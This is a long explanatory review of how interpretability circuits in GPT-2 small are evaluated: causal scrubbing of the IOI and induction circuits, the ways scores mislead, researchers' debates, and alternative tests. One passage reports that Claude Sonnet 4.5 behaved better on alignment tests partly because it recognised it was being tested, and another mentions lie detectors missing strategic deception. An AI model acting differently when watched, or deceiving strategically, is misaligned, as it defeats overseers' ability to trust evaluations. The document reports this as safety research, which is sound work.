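Each signal is 1 when it matches the original sentence and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 when the names are random. The heads therefore signal both where the repeated name first occurred and which name it is, and position matters more.

The circuit contains no MLPs, but the researchers left all of the model's MLPs running, and the model can't do the task without them. Knocking out the first MLP made the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any one of the others had little effect, but knocking out all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The published explanation therefore depends on components whose role it doesn't describe, and any causal scrubbing hypothesis based on it has to specify how to treat them.

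### Three checks on the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria, using mean ablation each time.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. With every head outside the circuit set to its average output, the logit difference was 0.46 (13%) below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

The paper also scores a naive circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative heads and omits some of the induction and Duplicate Token heads. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so this half-sized circuit was more faithful than the published one. Faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

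**Completeness** is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly after we remove any set of the circuit's heads from both. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and either is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works.

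There are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers could only sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps for the full circuit and larger ones for the naive circuit. A search for bad cases then found gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, which is 87% of the original logit difference. This figure is unrelated to the 87% for faithfulness. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the paper does not explain them.

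**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads such that, with those removed, removing that head too would change the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, though removing the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The minimality results also imply a second faithfulness score of 74%, since they list the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, compared with 3.56 for the full model. The number of sentences in the averages might explain the gap between 74% and 87%, because Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rises with that number. Whatever the cause, the circuit's faithfulness is less fixed than the 87% figure suggests.

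### How an average can give away the answer

These checks depend on what the averages contain. The team's early averages were taken over IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, so they still contained the fact that some name was repeated. This made the heads that detect repetition look unnecessary. Each average also came from a single template. If the order of the names is fixed within a template, the average also contains the position of the repeated name, which is the stronger of the two signals above.

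The final version of the paper takes its averages over ABC sentences, in which no name repeats, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". With these averages, removing either group of heads that had looked dispensable eliminates most of the circuit's logit difference. It falls from 2.62 to 0.60 without the three Duplicate Token heads, and to 0.97 without the four induction heads.

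The new averages still preserve what all the ABC sentences have in common, including the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues wanted this because they were explaining how the model chooses between two names. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for anyone who also wants to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

A student can avoid the early mistake by listing, before running the test, what every replacement sentence shares with the real one. The test can't show whether the model needs to compute anything on that list.

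### Variengien's two experiments

Variengien used the two-text version of causal scrubbing, where the second text was a sentence from the same template with a random subject and indirect object, and measured the mean logit difference over 100 sentences. No separate baseline is necessary, because if the model received only the second sentence, the mean logit difference between the original sentence's two names should be zero.

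The two experiments interpret the published diagram differently:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Only the circuit's own heads | The circuit's own heads, plus any head on certain routes into the circuit |
| MLPs | All of them, on every path | Only on those routes into the circuit |
| Connections between the circuit's heads | Direct, or through MLPs | Direct only |
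| Logit difference | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original | 50% | 22% |

In experiment 1, the hypothesis also distinguished between each head's queries, keys and values, and between positions, as the diagram does. This experiment is the more direct test of the paper's claims because it allowed the MLPs everywhere, and the paper never studied them.

Experiment 2 had to specify how information first enters the circuit. The Name Movers' keys and values came from the first MLP at "Mary" and at the first "John", along with everything that feeds into it there. Variengien also allowed every path from the embeddings to these inputs:

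- the S-Inhibition Heads' queries at the final token
- the Duplicate Token and induction heads' queries at the second "John"
- the Duplicate Token Heads' keys and values at "Mary" and at the first "John"
- the previous-token heads' values at the same two positions

Experiment 2 is stricter inside the circuit, but on these routes it allows heads that experiment 1 excludes. The score still fell by 28 points, which suggests that the circuit's heads communicate partly through the MLPs between them. For example, an MLP may transform a Duplicate Token Head's output before an S-Inhibition Head reads it. Several things changed at once, so we can't say how much of the fall is due to communication through MLPs.

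The scores may also be somewhat too high. If the other sentence repeated its own subject, as the comment's description suggests, the scrubbed paths still carried the information that a name was repeated, and perhaps its position. Causal scrubbing normally draws replacements from the dataset, so this isn't a mistake. But it preserves the same information as the team's early averages did, and replacements from ABC sentences might have produced lower scores.

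### How precise the two scores are

The comment gives the first result as 1.854 ± 2.127, where 2.127 is the standard deviation across sentences. The standard error is 0.21, or about 6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 61%, far below 87%.

The second result is 0.831 ± 2.127, with the same standard deviation as the first to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, because the comment also gives the standard deviation as 57% of the original logit difference in experiment 1 and 64% in experiment 2. If 2.127 is 57%, the original logit difference was about 3.7, and 64% of that is about 2.4. The standard error for experiment 2 is then 0.24, and the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The gap between the two experiments is about three standard errors if we treat the samples as independent, so it probably isn't noise.

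The logit difference varies widely across sentences. If it were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher logit in about 19% of sentences in experiment 1 and 36% in experiment 2, compared with under 1% for the intact model. These percentages are only estimates from the mean and standard deviation, since the comment doesn't report accuracy.

Variengien called the measurements extremely noisy and suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small. Word order may be another source of the noise. Miller and colleagues used mean ablation and found that the circuit is consistently more faithful when the subject's name comes first in the sentence.

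At a logit difference of 3.7, the correct name is about 40 times as probable as the wrong one. The scrubbed model still favors the correct name in both experiments, but only by a factor of about 6 at a logit difference of 1.854 and about 2.3 at 0.831.

### Why the score fell from 87%

Variengien gives two reasons for the fall from 87% to 50% and didn't test them separately.

One explanation is that resampling does more damage than mean ablation here. Attention, normalisation and MLPs don't just add up their inputs. If they did, swapping in activations from many sentences one at a time would give the same mean logit difference as swapping in their average. An activation from another sentence can contain a specific wrong name that later components respond to, while an average over many names doesn't resemble any one of them.

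Later work supports this explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested the same 26 heads, keeping or replacing whole heads and leaving the MLPs running. On a scale from 0 (no heads in the circuit) to 1 (the full model), the circuit scored 0.956 when the replacement activations were averages over ABC sentences and 0.644 when they came from individual ABC sentences. Changing only the type of replacement lowered the score by 31 points, close to the 37-point drop from 87% to 50%, although the two scales aren't identical. Miller and colleagues also found a clear drop when they switched from averages to resampling in tests of whole heads.

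The other reason is that causal scrubbing selects paths, while the paper's faithfulness test selected nodes. In the paper's test, the induction heads at the second "John" keep their correct output, and every later component can read it, including the Name Movers, even though the diagram has no arrow from the induction heads to them. In the scrubbing experiments, only the S-Inhibition Heads receive that correct output, and the Name Movers receive the induction heads' output from the other sentence.

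The evidence is mixed on whether this lowers the score. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit by keeping only the connections it specifies, and the scores went up. With the correct token positions, the median was well over 100%. Some of the connections that the diagram leaves out presumably reduce the logit difference, so cutting them pushes the score above 100%. Their test closely resembles experiment 1, so the conflicting results are puzzling. Different replacement sentences or a different treatment of the MLPs might explain them.

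No one appears to have published a replication of Variengien's two experiments. The closest result is the 0.644, which supports the general finding that the circuit does noticeably worse under resampling but doesn't confirm the 50% or 22% figures.

### What the circuit leaves out

The follow-up work also suggests what the missing paths do. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* looked at the rare sentences where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the published circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the other errors, the circuit gave the correct answer, so it was missing whatever caused those errors in the model.

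The researchers then searched for heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of errors reproduced on new sentences from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41% of the errors. The larger circuit is much harder to describe than the three-step explanation about names.

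Some of the added heads carry information about the object. In one example, the model wrongly continued "Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The larger circuit reproduced 137 additional errors of this kind. When the researchers gave its added heads the word "snack" in place of the object, the circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of those cases. Much of this effect went through the S-Inhibition Heads, which are in the published circuit but receive inputs missing from the published account.

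Other additions affect the Name Movers' keys at the correct name. Wang and colleagues had guessed that these keys contained little task-specific information, and they concentrated on the queries. Restoring the keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, so the guess was mostly reasonable but not entirely right.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the circuit's worst failures, and its results also suggested that the object matters. It used resampling and compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's. Across combinations of 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences, the average KL divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The test was harsh, since the replacement sentence could have a different object and place as well as different names.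 But the pattern makes sense, because a kiss suggests that the recipient is a person, while a bone might go to a dog. One of the IOI paper's authors had given almost the same example when a reader asked what the circuit might be missing.

### Prompts the three steps don't cover

Variengien's experiments tested which paths matter in ordinary IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues instead changed the sentences so that the three-step algorithm stops working, by adding an extra sentence about Mary so that both names occur twice. The table gives the full results, with the extra sentence about John as the control.

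| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

If the model followed the three steps exactly, the extra sentence about Mary would make it drop both names, leaving none to output. But it still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time, so it must do something besides dropping every name that occurs twice.

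A later forum post tested a milder version, in which "Mary" reappears in a place name: "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control replaced the second "Mary" with a neutral word such as "Cedar". Over 128 matched pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.07. The correct name had the higher logit 94.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% in the control.

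The Duplicate Token Heads attended from the second "Mary" back to the first about as strongly as they do for an ordinary repeated subject. But the S-Inhibition Heads still attended mostly to the second "John", so detecting a repeated name is evidently not enough to suppress it. The post reports attention patterns but no interventions, so it doesn't establish why the S-Inhibition Heads attend more to "John".

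These results suggest a better wording for a student's hypothesis: "The S-Inhibition Heads read the second mention of the subject and signal where the first one was." This wording fits both the signal experiments and the "Mary Park" result, and resampling could still refute it. The wording "The S-Inhibition Heads suppress any repeated name" is probably false.

### Variengien's verdict

In the comment, Variengien admitted to not really knowing how to interpret the two scores. Variengien's best guess was that the published circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) gives some support to the claim about the published circuit. It introduces a method that isolates one complete path at a time, from the embeddings to the logits, and on IOI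 the method recovered the circuit that earlier work had reported. The 63 additions needed to reproduce most of the model's errors support the claim that many other paths matter.

The scrubbing results led Variengien to think the explanation was worse than its faithfulness score had suggested, but the scrubbing scores were "not low enough to strongly question the claims from the paper".

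## Judging a score: wrong passes, harsh failures and the dispute over low numbers

Variengien and other researchers were unsure how to interpret a middling score. The field has no agreed pass mark, and scores can mislead because a false hypothesis can score 100% and one whose main idea is right can score badly.

The method ranks hypotheses sensibly in simple cases. In March 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three colleagues published *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, in which they tried the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order. The team tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders, and the scrubbed loss rose with the number of wrong steps. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. But the team also built false hypotheses that passed.

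### How a false hypothesis can score 100%

Suppose a student writes IOI sentences in which the repeated name is always a man's and the other name is always a woman's. A model could get them all right by outputting the woman's name. The hypothesis that the model outputs the name occurring only once would still score 100%, because both rules give the same name in every sentence and so allow the same swaps. To expose the mistake, the student needs sentences in which the woman's name repeats.

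A wrong explanation can score well even if the feature it names doesn't perfectly match the one the model uses. Suppose a model detects feature A, which is also the right answer, but the student thinks it detects feature B. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and they agree on 95% of inputs. The scrubbed model would still be right 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The student's mistake may be harmless on the test data, but *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that mechanisms with identical behaviour on one dataset can behave very differently on another.

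A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out something harmful. Redwood Research describes a model with a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other components that restrain the rule. On inputs where the rule works, the restraint only hurts. Redwood's example is the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. With invented numbers, the contributions to the logit difference might be:

| Component | Original model | Scrubbed model, on average |
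|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | +3 | +3 |
| Another helpful mechanism | +1 | 0 |
| Restraint on the rule | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

The student's hypothesis includes only the rule of thumb. The other two contributions come from unrelated sentences, so they average zero. The gain from omitting the restraint exactly cancels the loss from omitting the helpful mechanism, so the score is 100%.

Resampling can also make a model's errors smaller. Suppose the right answer is t + s, where s is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The model outputs t + s + e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors caused by interference from unrelated features. The errors are always both 1 or both −1, so they add up to 2 or −2, and the squared error is 4.

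A student now claims that only t matters, and the hypothesis lets the test take s, e₁ and e₂ from three different inputs. (The three must feed into different nodes, or the algorithm would use the same input for all of them.) The errors cancel half the time, so their average contribution falls from 4 to 2. Replacing s adds 2, which brings the total back to 4, so the hypothesis scores 100% although it misses half of what the model computes.

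In a stranger case, the hypothesis gives the model the answers. Redwood imagines a game in which a model has to guess the value of a bit that it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so the model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points.

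The false hypothesis is that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. The test therefore replaces half of the hard rounds with easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model then gets half of the hard rounds right and none wrong, so its average rises to about 2.6 points. Students should be suspicious of any interpretation graph with a node that computes the correct label.

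Sometimes the original model does no better than chance, so there is no performance to explain. In another example from *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the task is to say whether two bits differ, but the program just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit has the same average error, 0.5, which the post counts as 100% of the loss recovered. But shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero. Checking that the original model beats the shuffled-label baseline would catch this.

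### How a roughly right hypothesis can score badly

Causal scrubbing requires exact matching, which is awkward for continuous features. Suppose a model reads a number x, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and outputs it unchanged. A student correctly thinks that some component represents x, but no two inputs share the same x, so the student has to sort the numbers into groups. If we measure squared error, the same idea about the component recovers 75% of the loss with two groups (below and above 0.5) and 99% with ten.

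Redwood admits that it is inconsistent to require the features to match perfectly while accepting hypotheses that don't preserve performance perfectly. Its researchers experimented with a version in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, to allow near matches. That would also let them search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. They hadn't settled some basic questions, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

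A score can also be low because too few inputs match on a feature. If only three texts match, the algorithm keeps reusing the same three activations, and one odd text can lower the score a lot. Redwood suggests generating matching inputs instead of searching a dataset for them.

Small omissions also compound. If a test makes 20 replacements and each preserves 95% of the performance left by the others, only 36% remains. An omission that affects many paths can therefore lower the score far more than its importance in a verbal explanation would suggest. For example, letting the same tokens arrive by more routes raised the textbook induction hypothesis's score by 27 points.

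### An adversary who adds what the hypothesis left out

To catch false passes, Redwood proposes using an adversary, a person or program that can add to the hypothesis whatever changes the result most. Each addition marks something else as important, so the test has to preserve it. Redwood calls this making the hypothesis more specific, although here the test makes fewer replacements. If a hypothesis already includes everything that matters, no addition should change the result much.

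Preserving more of the model usually raises the score. If it lowers the score, the hypothesis was benefiting from an omission. Here is how the adversary would do on three of the examples above:

| False hypothesis | Result before | The adversary's addition | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule of thumb matters | Logit difference of 3 | The restraint matters | Logit difference of 2 |
| Only t matters | Squared error of 4 | e₁ and e₂ must come from the same input | Squared error of 6 |
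| The model outputs the name that occurs once | 100% | Nothing available | 100% |

The adversary can't help with the last one because the two rules give the same result on every sentence in the dataset, so telling them apart requires new sentences.

In a comment under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris suggested the related approach of picking whichever permitted swaps make the hypothesis look worst. One of the post's authors replied that this would catch their examples of errors cancelling out, but would probably reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

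Redwood only proposed the adversary and left some problems unsolved. An adversary might need to rewrite the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and nobody knew how to combine the two. The final explanation might also be too complicated for people to understand. A student can still do a simple version by hand, marking the omitted components as important one at a time and rerunning the test after each change.

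### What low scores meant to the people who produced them

Shlegeris changed position more than once. At first, Shlegeris took the low scores to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete. A few months after the research, Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that the biggest regret was having thought the numbers had a clear meaning. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but with scores like 20% and 50%, Shlegeris could only call the explanations partially correct. Shlegeris thought they might be good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

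In a later review, Shlegeris was much harsher about interpretability, though not about the method. Shlegeris called the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin", and said explanations score badly because they are unimpressive. Shlegeris also said the negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, and was glad they did. By then Shlegeris doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model.

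In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, another of the method's developers, recall that the scores shook them, but they also describe two other influences on the decision to leave. Greenblatt had studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was" and found a long list of small heuristics with no simple summary. For most uses of interpretability that the team considered, there was also an easier way to get the same result. Greenblatt's main lesson was that researchers often claim that a model computes X by doing Y when they have shown only that Y is part of how it computes X.

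Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, welcomed causal scrubbing when it came out but worried that it set too high a standard for what counts as a real circuit. Shlegeris rejected this and didn't see how a hypothesis could be true if it implied that certain swaps were harmless and they turned out to do damage. It was still unclear, though, how much a middling score should count against a hypothesis.

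The argument continued in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Nanda suggested that some of the missing performance might come from clumsy ablations. For example, swapping in an activation from another input may change the scale of the residual stream, or disrupt two heads that normally cancel each other out. A Redwood participant saw no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation could be wrong.

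The evidence favours Redwood on induction. The same heads scored 89% under the same kind of test after the researchers revised the hypothesis, so swapping activations can't by itself explain most of the shortfall in the earlier 35% score. Nanda's objection is more plausible for IOI, because nobody has published a revised IOI hypothesis that scores well under causal scrubbing, and the circuit's score fell by 31 points in a later study when only the type of ablation changed.

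In a reply to Shlegeris's review, Lawrence Chan gave another reason to think that good explanations can pass. Chan said that researchers had used causal scrubbing on many toy models with decent success. Chan's own implementation had supported the published explanation of a small network trained on modular arithmetic, which here means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Chan gave no scores, and a network trained on one narrow task is simpler than a language model. But the method is not broken if good explanations can pass it, though Chan agreed that its tendency to give low scores was part of why few people used it.

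### How much would be enough?

Much of the disagreement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was about what to compare a score with. One Redwood participant claimed that induction heads don't exist, meaning that no heads are well explained by "they do induction". The participant guessed that replacing an induction head with code that does strict induction might recover 10–20% of the loss. Nanda thought the heads mattered because they showed that the inside of a model isn't completely incomprehensible, and didn't claim that they do only induction.

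Those two positions are compatible because they start from different expectations. A head that clearly does some induction is good news if you expected it to be uninterpretable, but 20% is terrible if you hoped to account for everything the head does.

Greenblatt thought explanations of large models should reach about 99%, for much the same reason that 94% was a poor score in Chan's example. Greenblatt estimated, without checking the figures, that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance might describe only what GPT-3.5 could already do. Any dangerous ability that only GPT-4 had could be in the missing 2%.

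Nanda found this point compelling but doubted that anyone could reach 99%, since models probably contain many small heuristics that interact in messy ways. Nanda also argued that a stronger model does much better in a few places rather than slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those places directly. Along these lines, one participant proposed adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one and testing whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance on a task where the gap is wide.

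Nanda's best example of an explanation tested on ordinary text concerned a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses the copying of earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss, while a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Redwood's experiments showed the same trade-off between detail and score.

The 99% threshold makes sense for someone trying to rule out hidden dangers, but it would be a strange requirement for a student checking whether the previous-token head feeds the induction heads' keys.

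### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Shlegeris first responded to the confusion by proposing to judge explanations by a downstream task, something useful that an explanation should help with. Examples include constructing inputs that fool the model, or telling apart two mechanisms that lead to the same answer. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to look for explanations, but they would judge a project's success by the task. Similarly, language model developers train a model to predict text but judge it by how well it writes. In the later review, Shlegeris went further and recommended replacing faithfulness measures with such tasks.

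Nanda's team reached a similar position by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a move from complete reverse-engineering towards "proxy tasks", which give measurable feedback on present-day models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had improved the autoencoders' scores for loss recovered, but couldn't tell what a lower but non-zero error meant for anything else. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

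Their leading example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts and had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. That rough idea would have scored low on faithfulness, but it was enough to repair a safety test.

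Good performance on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. This detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, because otherwise success on a task doesn't show that the explanation helped.

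Not everyone accepts the change. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 autoencoder study discussed earlier, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding is still a workable goal. Nobody has a fully precise definition of it, but researchers can measure progress on scales where they are still far from the maximum score. One such measure replaces a model's real activations with the ones an explanation predicts, an approach similar to causal scrubbing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that a field that pursues both understanding and task performance will end up with only the second goal. According to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, the two sides disagree about methods because the field has never agreed on what would count as success.

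The most useful part of the downstream view for a class is that the task can be a prediction. Google DeepMind suggests finding the smallest change to a prompt that alters the model's behaviour in the way the explanation implies. The IOI paper's extra sentence about Mary is such a change, though thinking of it didn't require the full circuit. A fairer test of the 26 heads would check whether students who know them predict better than students who have seen only the three-step algorithm.

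### Which conclusions the scores support

A low score is fairly strong evidence against the hypothesis as written, provided the code works and the test has enough suitable inputs. It is weaker evidence against the main idea, since one bad detail can cause most of the damage. A high score is weaker evidence than it looks because there are so many ways for a false hypothesis to pass. For the two circuits, this suggests the following readings:

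| Score | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, textbook induction | The three routes leave out much of the information that these two heads use | The heads don't do induction, or spend 65% of their effort on something else |
| 89%, revised induction | On the filtered web text, the listed inputs account for most of the heads' average benefit | We know what the heads do with those inputs |
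| 50%, IOI circuit with all MLPs | The circuit's heads still favour the right name when the other heads read another sentence, but by much less than the full model | We understand half of the mechanism |
| 22%, IOI circuit with direct connections only | Direct connections between the circuit's heads are not enough to reproduce most of the preference | Communication through MLPs accounts for exactly the 28 points lost since the first experiment |

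## Choosing between causal scrubbing and other circuit tests

Causal scrubbing tests whether certain activations inside the network can be swapped without hurting the model's performance. A student may be more interested in whether a component has the effect the explanation predicts, or whether the model can do without a particular head. Other tests check these claims directly, and most take less work to set up.

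### Swaps that should change the answer

In the toy model, node A checks whether the first of three numbers is above 3, B checks the second, and the answer is true if either check succeeds. On (2, 1, 7) both checks fail, so the answer is false. In causal scrubbing, we can replace A's activation only with one from an input where A's check also fails. An interchange intervention can use any input, so we can take A's activation from (8, 0, 4) and test the hypothesis's prediction that the answer will become true.

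To run this test, a student writes the explanation as an algorithm that gives an answer for every combination of intermediate values, then makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and should output true if both pairs match or neither does. There are 81 possible inputs, so swapping one intermediate result gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 cases, and swapping both gives 531,441. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

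The theory of causal abstraction clarifies how the methods differ. In causal scrubbing, the algorithm only determines which inputs count as equivalent. Nobody intervenes on the algorithm, so the test never compares a change in the algorithm with the matching change in the network.

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a hypothesis that includes parts that do nothing. Suppose components A and C both check whether the first number in the input is above 3, but the network uses only A. A student claims that the network's answer is true if either A or C is true. Causal scrubbing gives this claim a score of 100%, because it only swaps in activations from inputs that give the same result on the check. An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. If we take C's activation from an input starting with 8 and put it into a run on an input starting with 2, the answer should change to true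 under the student's claim, but the network's answer stays false.

Interchange interventions leave the parts of the network outside the hypothesis running on the original input, so a high score doesn't show that those parts carry nothing relevant. Accuracy also doesn't reflect any influence too weak to change the answer.

Random pairs of inputs can make the test too easy to pass. If each number in the toy model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, only 19% of random swaps at A should change the answer. A component with no effect would therefore score 81%. Students should report accuracy separately for the swaps that should change the answer.

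Wang and colleagues had already made this kind of swap for IOI when they reversed the position signal. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, turns the idea into a score. It compares GPT-2 small's logits after each swap with those predicted by an algorithm based on the repeated name and its position. For position, the best method tested had a mean squared error of 1.93, or a typical error of about 1.4 logits, so the algorithm only roughly describes what those heads do.

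The main drawback is having to write an algorithm that predicts answers. For the naive induction hypothesis, a student would have to add a claim about which token the heads favour.

### Ablation and the choices it involves

The test that takes the least compute is ablating one head at a time. Covering every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per batch of prompts. Each run tests whether the model can do without one head while the others keep working.

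Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran such a survey with zero ablation and subtracted the damage each ablation did to predictions on ordinary text. On IOI, Name Mover head 9.6 ranked 138th out of 144, since backup heads take over when it is missing. An agent that Khadka trained to find important heads mostly chose S-Inhibition Heads, and there were no Name Movers among the ten heads it chose most often. On induction, head 5.5 ranked third, but two other heads that researchers usually class as induction heads ranked 129th and 130th. A low rank in this kind of survey is therefore poor evidence that a head has no role.

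The usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside a circuit, needs little more than a list of heads or edges. But in 2024 Miller and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the details. They list six choices:

- whether the parts are whole heads, separate queries, keys and values, or single neurons
- whether to replace nodes, edges or complete paths
- what to replace them with
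- whether to do so at every token position
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. With different choices, the published score of 87% for the IOI circuit could have been above 100% or below 0%.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation erases those positions, which makes the edge essential, but resampling makes it unnecessary because the replacement contains the same positions. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they had used resampling while the reference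 circuit assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit was also based on resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Later work has made the problem look worse. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that evidence for a circuit doesn't hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. A student can partly address this by choosing the method in advance and repeating the test with one other kind of ablation. If the two scores differ a lot, the report should include both.

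The rules of causal scrubbing determine several of these choices, but Miller and colleagues did not test complete paths in their experiments because of the computation required.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score has no built-in pass mark. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tried to supply one with three strict tests, which it applied to six circuits. The two circuits from models compiled to run a known program passed all three tests, while the induction and IOI circuits did less well.

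| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Induction | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model on roughly half of the inputs (40–60%) | Fails (3%) | Fails (24%) |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind: without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Passes (p = 0.67) | Fails (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Contain only edges that matter more than most randomly added ones | Passes | Fails |

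In the original table of results a tick means that the circuit passes, although the caption describes it the other way round.

Induction passed two of the tests, which doesn't conflict with the 35% from causal scrubbing. The tests examined a set of edges that an automated search, using zero ablation, found in a two-layer attention-only model, rather than the textbook explanation. None of the tests checks what information the edges carry.

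The independence result is also weaker than it looks. A circuit passes if the test finds no relationship, and the researchers didn't measure how often the test would miss a real one. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that does much better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest passes.

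The IOI circuit failed all three tests, but it is clearly not an arbitrary piece of the model, since it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. About 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

They also concluded that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by. When they replaced activations with ones from similar sentences, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

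Once a student has a list of edges, the software accompanying these tests can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. The tests are useful for checking whether a circuit is too big or leaves something out.

### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues cite both of the 2024 papers, and their benchmark takes a different approach. Instead of judging one circuit, it compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit it calculates

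faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the "empty circuit" is the model with every component ablated. The benchmark summarises the curve of faithfulness against size in two numbers. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits reached 120% faithfulness at nearly every size would score about 1.2 on performance, which looks excellent, but 0.2 on distance from the model. Distance is the better measure for a student who wants to know how the model works.

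The IOI task has 40,000 sentences, and a hidden test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the public test sentences right. The table shows some of the distances for this model.

| How the method chooses edges | Distance from the model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 |
| By patching each edge in turn | 0.02 |
| By fast estimates of the same effects, using activations from matched sentences | 0.03 |
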